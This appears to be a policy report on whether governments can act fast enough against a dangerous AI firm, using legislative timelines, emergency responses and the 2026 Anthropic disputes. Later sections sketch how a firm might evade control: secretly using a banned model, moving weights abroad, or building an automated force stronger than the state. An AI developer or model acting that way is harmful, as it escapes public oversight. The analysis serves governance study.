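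### Years for laws, rules and weapons

Major American laws often take about two years to become law. The CHIPS Act had support in both parties and gave companies money to build semiconductor factories, but President Biden signed it 26 months after members of Congress introduced the first version in June 2020. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened control of banks, became law in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

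After a law is signed, agencies may still need years to write the rules that carry it out. Dodd-Frank required regulators to stop banks from making certain risky trades with their own money, and five agencies then took 41 months to agree on the rule. It came more than five years after the crisis that prompted it. GAO found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years, on average, to issue a major standard, with a range from 15 months to 19 years.

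Environmental reviews can also delay construction for years. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that full reviews finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023, and reviews have become faster since. Even two years is long for the AI industry. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 AI chips running in an old Memphis factory in 122 days.

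Weapons programmes take the longest. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for a major programme to deliver its first usable capability at more than 12 years. That figure will probably rise, because several programmes have delayed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates. The military also has a rapid route, which should take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on technology that wasn't ready. If a firm's machines doubled in number every year, it would have 32 times as many by the end of a five-year programme that finished on time.

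Vetoes only partly explain the delay. In June 2026 GAO complained that officials often measure success by money spent. Successful companies keep revising their plans as they learn what customers need, and they increase funding as a product shows results. The Department of War adopted a reform strategy in November 2025 that uses some of these methods. According to GAO, the department had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim.

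The US Defense Department can buy much faster when a product already exists. In July 2025 it gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, and five months later it opened a service based on Google's Gemini to about three million people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also let lower-ranking commanders buy small drones directly, and treated the drones more like ammunition than aircraft. In December 2025 the department invited manufacturers to compete for about $1 billion of drone orders, and planned to have the first 30,000 drones by July 2026.

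Such plans may fall short. Replicator, an earlier programme, was launched in August 2023 to field thousands of autonomous machines within two years, but reportedly fielded only hundreds. Buying AI quickly also strengthens a government only while the sellers cooperate.

### AI policy in Washington and Brussels

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to tell the government about their plans and share their safety test results. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes this as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI, although it never required companies to run any particular test. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked Biden's order four months later.

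Congress passed no law to replace Biden's executive order on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left the states free to act but set no federal standard. That December Trump issued an order meant to discourage state laws, and an order in June 2026 created a voluntary channel for early access to models. By early December 2026, 37 months after Biden's order, several bills on frontier AI were pending and none had passed. Over the same period the leading models went from answering questions to doing a day's skilled work by themselves.

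Congress can legislate on AI when hardly anyone objects. The Take It Down Act was signed in May 2025, 11 months after it was introduced. It criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The victims were easy to identify, and no large company wanted to defend the practice.

California regulated frontier AI sooner than the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. Like the federal government, the state has two legislative chambers and an executive with a veto, but one party controls all three. This fits George Tsebelis's point that even many veto players cause much less delay when they think alike.

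The European Union took 63 months to get from proposing the AI Act to being able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no specific rules for these models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, negotiators had to add such rules to a bill designed for other products. They reached a political deal in December 2023, and the act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, but the Commission could start enforcing them only in August 2026. About half of the total time, 32 months, passed between the political deal and the start of enforcement.

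Much of that last delay was deliberate, to give companies time to comply and the Commission time to hire people. A legislature could shorten it in an emergency. The slow start is harder to avoid, since nobody in 2021 could have written good rules for models that did not yet exist.

### What happens in an emergency

Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion in a three-page proposal. The House of Representatives rejected the rescue plan on 29 September, and share prices plunged. President Bush signed a revised version on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman failed.

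Covid produced an even faster response. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 and signed a relief act worth about $2.2 trillion two weeks later, after the Senate had passed it by 96 votes to none. How soon people received money under the act depended on which office had to deliver it. The tax authorities were paying money into bank accounts by mid-April, but unemployment benefits went through state systems like the one Pahlka worked on, and some people waited months for them.

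Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, began in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine in December. The government saved time by paying companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that much of the Covid response was still slow. The Centers for Disease Control botched its own Covid test and kept others from testing in the meantime, so officials could not track the outbreak. Shulman thinks Operation Warp Speed was large by historical standards but that spending ten times as much would have been worthwhile. European governments haggled over vaccine prices, and he estimates that they lost $10 or $100 for each dollar they saved. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers could have produced results months earlier, but arguments over how to produce a suitable strain of the virus delayed them. Committees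 also went home for the weekend when they could have decided three days sooner.

He blames many of these delays on incentives. A politician who pays for a vaccine that fails looks foolish, but voters rarely blame anyone for a vaccine that arrives three months later than it could have.

Congress could act quickly on the banks for much the same reasons as on Covid. The harm was visible, and the government could ease it by spending money. An order against an AI firm that had not yet hurt anybody would have neither advantage.

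But governments do sometimes coerce businesses in emergencies. On 13 October 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of nine large banks and got them all to agree that day to accept government investment, which some did not want. He could press them because they depended on the government's guarantees and on regulators who could declare them short of capital. In March 2020 state governors used existing emergency powers to close most shops and restaurants within about two weeks. Both cases suggest that governments can quickly give orders to businesses in an emergency, at least when the businesses cannot resist.

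TikTok is a closer parallel to an AI firm, because it was a popular technology company that fought back. Trump first tried to force its Chinese owner to sell the American business in August 2020, but courts blocked him. In March 2024 members of Congress introduced a bill with the same aim, and Biden signed it 50 days later. The company sued and lost in the Supreme Court in January 2025. Trump returned to office that month and repeatedly declined to enforce the law, and the sale went through in January 2026, 21 months after Biden signed the bill. TikTok had few defenders in Washington in 2024 because its owner was based in a rival country, and an American AI firm that supplied the army would have more.

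### China and the price of fewer vetoes

China can move much faster against a large company. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by his payments company, Ant Group. There was no vote, and no court was going to reverse the decision.

China can write rules quickly. The government published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and had a final version in force four months later. Officials made the final version milder because companies and researchers had objected to the draft. The European Union took almost ten times as long to bring its AI Act into force, though the act covers far more.

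China's speed has drawbacks. The campaign against technology companies that began with Ant wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value and frightened investors for years. Letting few people block a decision also leaves few people able to correct a bad one. Smith points out that China rejected Western vaccines and relied on its own, which were far less effective. It kept its severe Covid restrictions until December 2022 and then dropped them almost overnight, before enough elderly people had received booster doses.

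A government with fewer vetoes may also find it harder to notice a problem. Shulman suggests that local officials in Wuhan tried to keep early news of the virus from their superiors because a panic could have damaged their careers. If that is right, the government lost time before its power to command could help. An official who feared punishment for approving a dangerous AI project would have the same reason to keep quiet.

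China can also be slow. The Communist Party announced in 2013 that it would gradually raise the retirement age, and the legislature approved the change in 2024. Delay was politically convenient because the reform was unpopular. One-party rule seems to speed up decisions that leaders consider urgent, and they would certainly consider a challenge from an AI firm urgent.

### Three windows

These durations can be compared with the time left for a decision in the earlier hypothetical, in which officials needed five months to understand a firm's suspicious orders for robot parts and four to shut the plants. Those two steps take nine months, which leaves 27 months for the decision if the window is three years, three months if it is one year, and no time if it is three months.

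| Decision | Time taken | Three-year window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 12 months late | 36 months late |
| CHIPS Act, introduction to signature | 26 months | 1 month to spare | 23 months late |
| Dodd-Frank Act, Lehman's collapse to signature | 22 months | 5 months to spare | 19 months late |
| China's generative AI rules, draft to entry into force | 4 months | 23 months to spare | 1 month late |
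| TikTok law, introduction to signature | 2 months | 25 months to spare | 1 month to spare |
| Bank rescue, Lehman's collapse to signature | Under 1 month | Over 26 months to spare | Over 2 months to spare |

Three years would probably be just long enough for ordinary American lawmaking to authorise a shutdown, provided that the law needed no detailed rules afterwards, but too short to build new capabilities. A major weapons programme begun at the first warning would still be nine years from delivery when the three years ended, and on Lewis's estimate a rebuilt corps of experienced inspectors would be at least seven years away. The government would have to rely mostly on the people and weapons it already had, plus whatever it could buy ready-made.

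If a government has only three months to act, the number of people who can block the decision makes no difference. Even a dictator who decided instantly would be six months late, because noticing the problem and enforcing the decision take nine months in total. Only faster warnings and faster enforcement could help. Governments have sped up warnings before. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that a system set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the White House cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour within a year. But such a system saves time only after somebody has recognised what needs reporting.

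Vetoes matter most when the government has about a year to respond. Congress would have three months of that year to act, a deadline it has met for banks, a pandemic and TikTok. The banks and the pandemic had already caused visible harm when Congress acted. A response like the one to TikTok would fit within the year only if enforcement took the four months assumed here. If enforcement took as long as the actual TikTok sale, the whole response would take 28 months, 16 months too long.

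## What governments can do without a new law, and what happened in 2026

US law already gives the president and other officials standing powers that they can sometimes use against a dangerous firm without waiting for Congress. Congress wrote most of these powers for wars, shortages or foreign enemies, so officials usually have to stretch them to cover an American AI firm. In 2026 the Trump administration used three of them against Anthropic and threatened to use a fourth.

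### The main standing powers

The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', and it was also the legal basis for President Biden's reporting rule for AI firms. But a company may turn down a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Lawyers could argue for months over whether a ban on certain military uses is one of those terms. The act doesn't clearly allow an official to stop a firm's research, except indirectly, by taking up its computing power. Anyone who wilfully breaks the act's rules risks a year in prison and a fine of $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier AI firm.

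Export controls carry much heavier penalties, including up to 20 years in prison. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without first writing a general rule. Congress also exempted most decisions under the act from ordinary court review, so a company challenging one would have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The main limit is that these controls concern transfers abroad or to foreign nationals, so a firm whose American staff used a model in Texas to design weapons would not be exporting anything.

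The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has a similar limit, because it covers only threats that come largely from abroad. After declaring an emergency over such a threat, the president can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, lists the act among the laws that might apply to AI models. The president could use it to cut a firm off from foreign investors and suppliers, but it is poorly suited to a threat from an American company. It also exempts informational materials and personal communications, which is one reason courts blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

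Two other laws let officials exclude a supplier whose technology they consider a security risk. Their wording is similar, but the differences decided the Anthropic cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Secretary of War | The head of an agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
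| What officials must do first | Consult colleagues, find in writing that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, and tell Congress | Make a similar written finding, and let the supplier respond first unless the matter is urgent |
| Who reviews it | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |

Both powers apply to what the government and its contractors buy. Neither lets an official enter a company's building, halt its research or stop its private customers from using its products.

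### Truman and the steel mills

None of these powers clearly lets a president take over an AI company. In 1952 President Truman tried to take over most of the country's steel mills without a law authorizing it. The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union planned to strike over pay. On 8 April, hours before the strike was due to start, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Their presidents stayed on as managers for the government, and the mills ran much as before.

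A federal judge ruled against Truman on 29 April, but an appeals court let him keep the mills while the case continued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution to issue such an order, and that neither gave it to him. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Truman gave the mills back on the day of the ruling, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

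Judges still rely on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had not addressed the matter, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. A president who seized an AI firm today would probably argue that Congress had not addressed the matter.

Truman had a lawful alternative, because the Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property for defence, but his lawyers said the procedure was too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that part of the act lapse in 1953, so a president now has less authority to seize a plant than Truman had.

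The steel companies lost control of their mills for 55 days and got them back intact. A court might not be able to undo the seizure of an AI firm as fully. In 55 days officials could copy the weights of every model the firm owned. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but it would be very hard to check that they had.

### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Defense Department kept the firm's two limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the firm's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

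The department first demanded "all lawful uses" that autumn, when it and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. In emails to the department, Dario Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

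Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the firm's concerns understandable, but told it to accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

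At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it, including Hegseth's, would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the firm was unhelpful in the meantime. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the supply-chain designation, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

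Agencies obeyed before anyone had made a formal finding. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude.

Hegseth made the formal findings on 3 March, one under each of the two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic received them the next day. They were narrower than his post, covering only the department's own systems and its contractors' work on those systems. On 5 March the chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

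Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, District Judge Rita Lin suspended the posts and the finding under section 3252 on 26 March. The government then removed the labels from Anthropic and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

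On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the finding under section 4713. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Department of War obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

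On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the firm for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. In his post, Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the four-page memo behind the formal finding, Under Secretary Emil Michael blamed the increased risk partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had known about the two limits for two years but called them a security risk only after the quarrel became public.

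She also found that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting, and that it had shown no urgent reason not to. The statute covers an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she concluded that Anthropic didn't fit that description. Michael had warned that the firm could disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it.

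The government's conduct made its fears harder to believe. Hegseth had suggested using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant that Claude was essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the finding, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close". Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but nothing in section 3252 allowed it to order every military contractor to boycott Anthropic. She rejected a separate claim that Trump's directive had violated the separation of powers.

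### Why the appeals court ruled for the government

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other finding by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that Anthropic admits it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that Claude had refused government users more than once. The firm and the department had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

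The central question was what "otherwise manipulate" means. Katsas held that a company manipulates a product when it deliberately shapes what the product will do, whatever its motive. He accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". He thought Lin could reasonably read section 3252 as requiring hostility, because it refers to an adversary and to subversion, but that section 4713 does not require it.

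He also accepted Hegseth's view that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The National Law Review explains that the judges thought the department could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each use of Claude system by system. They doubted that the finding had badly damaged Anthropic's reputation, since investors had reportedly valued the firm at more than $900 billion afterward. The majority thought a hearing after the decision was enough because the department had a legitimate need to act quickly.

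On free speech, the court used the same history as Lin and reached the opposite conclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department had responded by giving it a contract. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only after the talks failed.

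Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. A broader reading, she argued, would let the government call any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked. The National Law Review says the majority's reading might cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, because the company could "deny" the government its product. Because Henderson thought the statute didn't authorise the finding, she did not need to decide the free speech question. At the hearing in May she had called the department's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

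The two rulings are compatible on the wording of the statutes but conflict on the facts about speech. Each court had a reasonable explanation for the timing, since the failed talks and the public quarrel happened in the same few weeks. Lin's explanation fits Hegseth's post better, because a dispute over one contract term doesn't explain why he tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated business. The appeals court's explanation is stronger for the formal finding, which covered only the department's systems and work.

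Lin and Katsas also differed over which models to consider. Lin looked at the models the department already had, which Anthropic could not alter. Katsas pointed out at the hearing that the department would soon need newer ones, and that AI would be "totally different" in three months. A government that relies on a private model has to trust the company again with every new version.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive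 in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). For now Lin's permanent injunction blocks one finding, and the other remains in force.

### Eighteen days in June

While both cases were under way, the government used export controls against Anthropic. The firm had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but added safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected users. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

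On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that people might be able to bypass the safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. On Friday morning the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and other senior officials met to discuss what to do.

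Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic late that afternoon. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) had confirmed by shortly after midnight that both models were down. The order therefore took effect in under seven hours, less than two days after Jassy's warning.

Lutnick imposed the ban on foreign users through a licence requirement. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds for it. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation allows the Commerce Department to require a licence where foreign military intelligence services might obtain an item. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. The firm cut off Americans too because it could not identify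 foreign users at such short notice.

Both grounds were open to challenge. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies. Others said that customers use these models remotely while the models stay on computers in the United States, and that export rules don't control remote access. If they are right, Anthropic might have won in court. It chose to negotiate, and no judge ruled on the order.

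The public evidence for the order is thin. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As the firm understood it, someone had got Fable 5 to find security flaws by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix any errors. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. That complaint is about trust and doesn't show how dangerous the flaw was.

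Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. His department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with the firm to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), although no law required such approval before a release.

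The order may have influenced other companies. Mondaq reports that on 26 June another AI developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

### Speed, aim and review

The executive acted within hours in all three cases, and courts took weeks to respond.

| | Steel seizure | Action against Anthropic over its contract | June export order |
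|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Hours | Hours for the first agencies | Under 7 hours |
| First ruling against the government | After 21 days | After 27 days | None |
| Main rulings | Against the government after 55 days | Against it after 181 days, for it after 210 | None |
| Outcome | Truman returned the mills | One finding blocked, one in force | The department lifted it after 18 days |

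These times are strong evidence against the claim that American government is too slow to control a firm. In the earlier hypothetical, an official who already had the power to act took a month to decide and four more to shut the firm's plants. The June order suggests that both steps could take a day or two if the target is an online service. Shutting a robot factory would take longer, because officials would have to send people to occupy or dismantle it. Finding the danger may take longer still. In June the government learned of the weakness from another company, after the model went on sale.

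Both actions were poorly targeted. Hegseth's post went far beyond what the statute allowed and frightened companies with no military connection. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about it. The June order targeted foreigners because no available power covered a model that was unsafe for anyone to use.

The courts restrained the government, but unevenly. Lin suspended the government-wide ban within a month. A company seeking quick relief from the June order would have been less likely to get it, because that order ended in less time than Lin had needed to suspend the ban. A president could put pressure on a firm with a series of such orders, each ending before a judge could rule, and never have to defend them. But a court that could suspend an order in 21 or 27 days could also do so when the order was justified, and a dangerous firm would ask for that on the first day.

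The supply-chain finding was also a weak way to make Anthropic obey. The firm says it lost billions of dollars in business, but it sued rather than accept the department's terms. A customer can't force a supplier to change its product by leaving, even if the loss hurts. The export order did change Anthropic's behavior, because disobeying it could have meant prison.

### What neither episode tests

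In both disputes the government restricted products that a company was selling lawfully, and the company obeyed. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could expect a fair hearing in court. A firm that expected to become stronger than the state within months would care much less about selling shares or getting a fair hearing.

The orders also did not cover the activities that would matter most in a real confrontation. No official told Anthropic to stop training models, to hand over their weights or to let inspectors in. The June order didn't forbid the firm's American employees to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so they could have kept using both inside the company. Officials could also easily check that Anthropic had complied, because every customer could see that the models were no longer available. To check whether the firm had stopped using a model internally, they would have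 needed someone inside the company.

A firm could resist without violence by keeping a service running while it sued, switching off the public version but still using the model in secret, or moving the weights to a data centre abroad. The government would then have to send marshals, or persuade power companies and cloud providers to cut the firm off, though neither episode reached that stage.

During the Second World War, Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to follow the government's orders in a labour dispute, and President Roosevelt had the company's Chicago headquarters seized. When Avery would not leave his office in April 1944, two soldiers carried him out. This is good evidence that an American government will use troops against a defiant executive. But the soldiers were willing to obey, and Avery had nobody to defend him, whereas an executive with an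 automated army would have machines to defend him.

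## Whether a government that depends on a firm will act against it

President Roosevelt could have soldiers carry Sewell Avery out of his office at Montgomery Ward because the country could do without Avery. The chief executive of an AI firm would be harder to remove if the army planned its operations with the firm's models and millions of people had their savings in its shares. The president would have the same legal powers and soldiers as Roosevelt had, but might decide not to use them.

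Nobody has to take a bribe for this to happen. In the earlier example of suspicious orders, a firm that showed the pattern had about a 16 percent chance of secretly building a military force. Let *q* be that chance, *V* the value officials place on stopping a dangerous firm, and *D* what it would cost them to do without the firm. If they are sure they can stop it, they have reason to act when

*q* × *V* > *D*

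Suppose *V*, the value of stopping a firm that is a real threat, is 100, and the chance that the firm is a threat is 16 percent. Stopping it is then worth 16 to the government, which will act if *D*, the loss from doing without the firm, is 5. If *D* is 30, the government will wait until the evidence puts the chance above 30 percent, giving the firm more time. The government's reasons to contain a firm all raise *V*. Dependence raises *D*, and a firm can increase that dependence just by selling good products.

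### What the Department of War bought

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records that the outlet sued to obtain. The records cover the four July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even at the full $200 million each, these contracts are small for the industry. Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would together spend $735 billion to $750 billion on buildings and machines in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the combined value of the four contracts in less than ten hours.

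Government work brought in only about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so the threat of losing it gave the department little leverage. Palantir has much more to lose, because about 42 percent of its second-quarter revenue came from US government customers.

Under the contracts, the firms and the department also exchange information, which gives both sides leverage. The firms brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. In return they may receive briefings on military missions and threats, and they advise the department on its AI strategy. They also agreed to forecast the risks of coming models so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. If the department relied on these forecasts, it would depend on a firm for the first warning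 that the firm was dangerous.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to place engineers inside the military, including in combatant commands. The engineers can teach officers how the models work, but officers may come to depend on their help. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the final contract has no such clause. Models that rarely refuse would give a firm less say over particular operations, but the military would depend on the firm just as much.

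### Seven months to remove Claude

In the Anthropic dispute, dependence made officials more willing to act. After the January raid in Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Claude was then the only AI model authorised for classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wondered what would happen if the software refused to work during the next fight. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) recounts that he took this worry to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and that the leadership realised it had no alternative supplier.

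This is good evidence against the simple claim that a dependent government will do nothing. But the department was punishing a supplier for holding something back. A firm that wanted to grow stronger than the state could give the generals everything they asked for, and the department would then not have this reason to punish it.

Other suppliers signed up quickly. On 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. On 1 May the department signed agreements with seven firms (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

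The replacement was much slower. In mid-March the department's AI chief said it would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran to other products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some staff went back to querying data by hand in Excel, Air Force Times (2026) reported. The six-month deadline passed in late August, but the military was still using Claude against Iran in late September. The department confirmed on 5 October that it had stopped, 220 days after the order. Claude was part of Maven, the Palantir system that organises the military's intelligence, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

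So a government can replace one AI supplier, even during a war, if rivals have similar models. That gives it leverage over each firm, though it still depends just as much on the firms as a group. The time needed to switch could still matter. In the earlier hypothetical, an official with a standing power had eighteen months to stop a firm and needed ten. If he first waited seven months for the army to replace the firm's models, he would have one month to spare.

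Rockets are harder to replace. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 big national-security launches in 2025. That June, President Trump quarrelled publicly with SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, and threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk said he would retire the capsule that carries astronauts to the space station, then withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. Trump had a motive and the legal means to punish the firm, and the government's dependence on it seems to have stopped him. But he was angry rather than afraid, and if he had feared the firm he might have accepted the loss of its launches.

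### Why governments keep changing their approach

In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that no government can get the most out of private experts and also control them fully, because strict control makes the experts less useful and the most capable experts are the hardest to control. They distinguish four ways of handling this trade-off, and expect the choice to depend on how fast technology is changing and how intense the rivalry between states is.

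| Approach | What the state does | When they expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its resources with those of firms | Technical change and rivalry are both moderate |
| Soft regulation | Encourages voluntary codes | Fast technical change matters most |
| Centralised capacity-building | Develops its own expertise so that it can do without firms | Rivalry matters most |
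| Hard regulation | Sets binding rules, monitors firms and punishes violations | Both are strong |

They traced American policy on autonomous weapons and found that it had moved through all four in this order, because each left officials dissatisfied. Under their theory, the conditions of 2026 call for hard regulation. The government was hard on Anthropic, but it also embedded OpenAI's engineers and accepted voluntary safety standards from the industry. The theory explains why policy keeps shifting better than it predicts what a government will do about a firm it can't replace.

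### Shares, savings and spending

By October 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 deals for company shares or rights to acquire them, costing around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The biggest chip holding was 9.9 percent of Intel, which cost $8.9 billion. The holding's value rose as high as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion.

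OpenAI has proposed a similar arrangement, offering the government a 5 percent stake worth about $42.6 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. Sam Altman suggested that other leading AI developers give up the same share. A fund holding such stakes could pay a dividend to American households, according to Deutscher (2026) in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. Trump has since told Time that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As of July, Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the administration.

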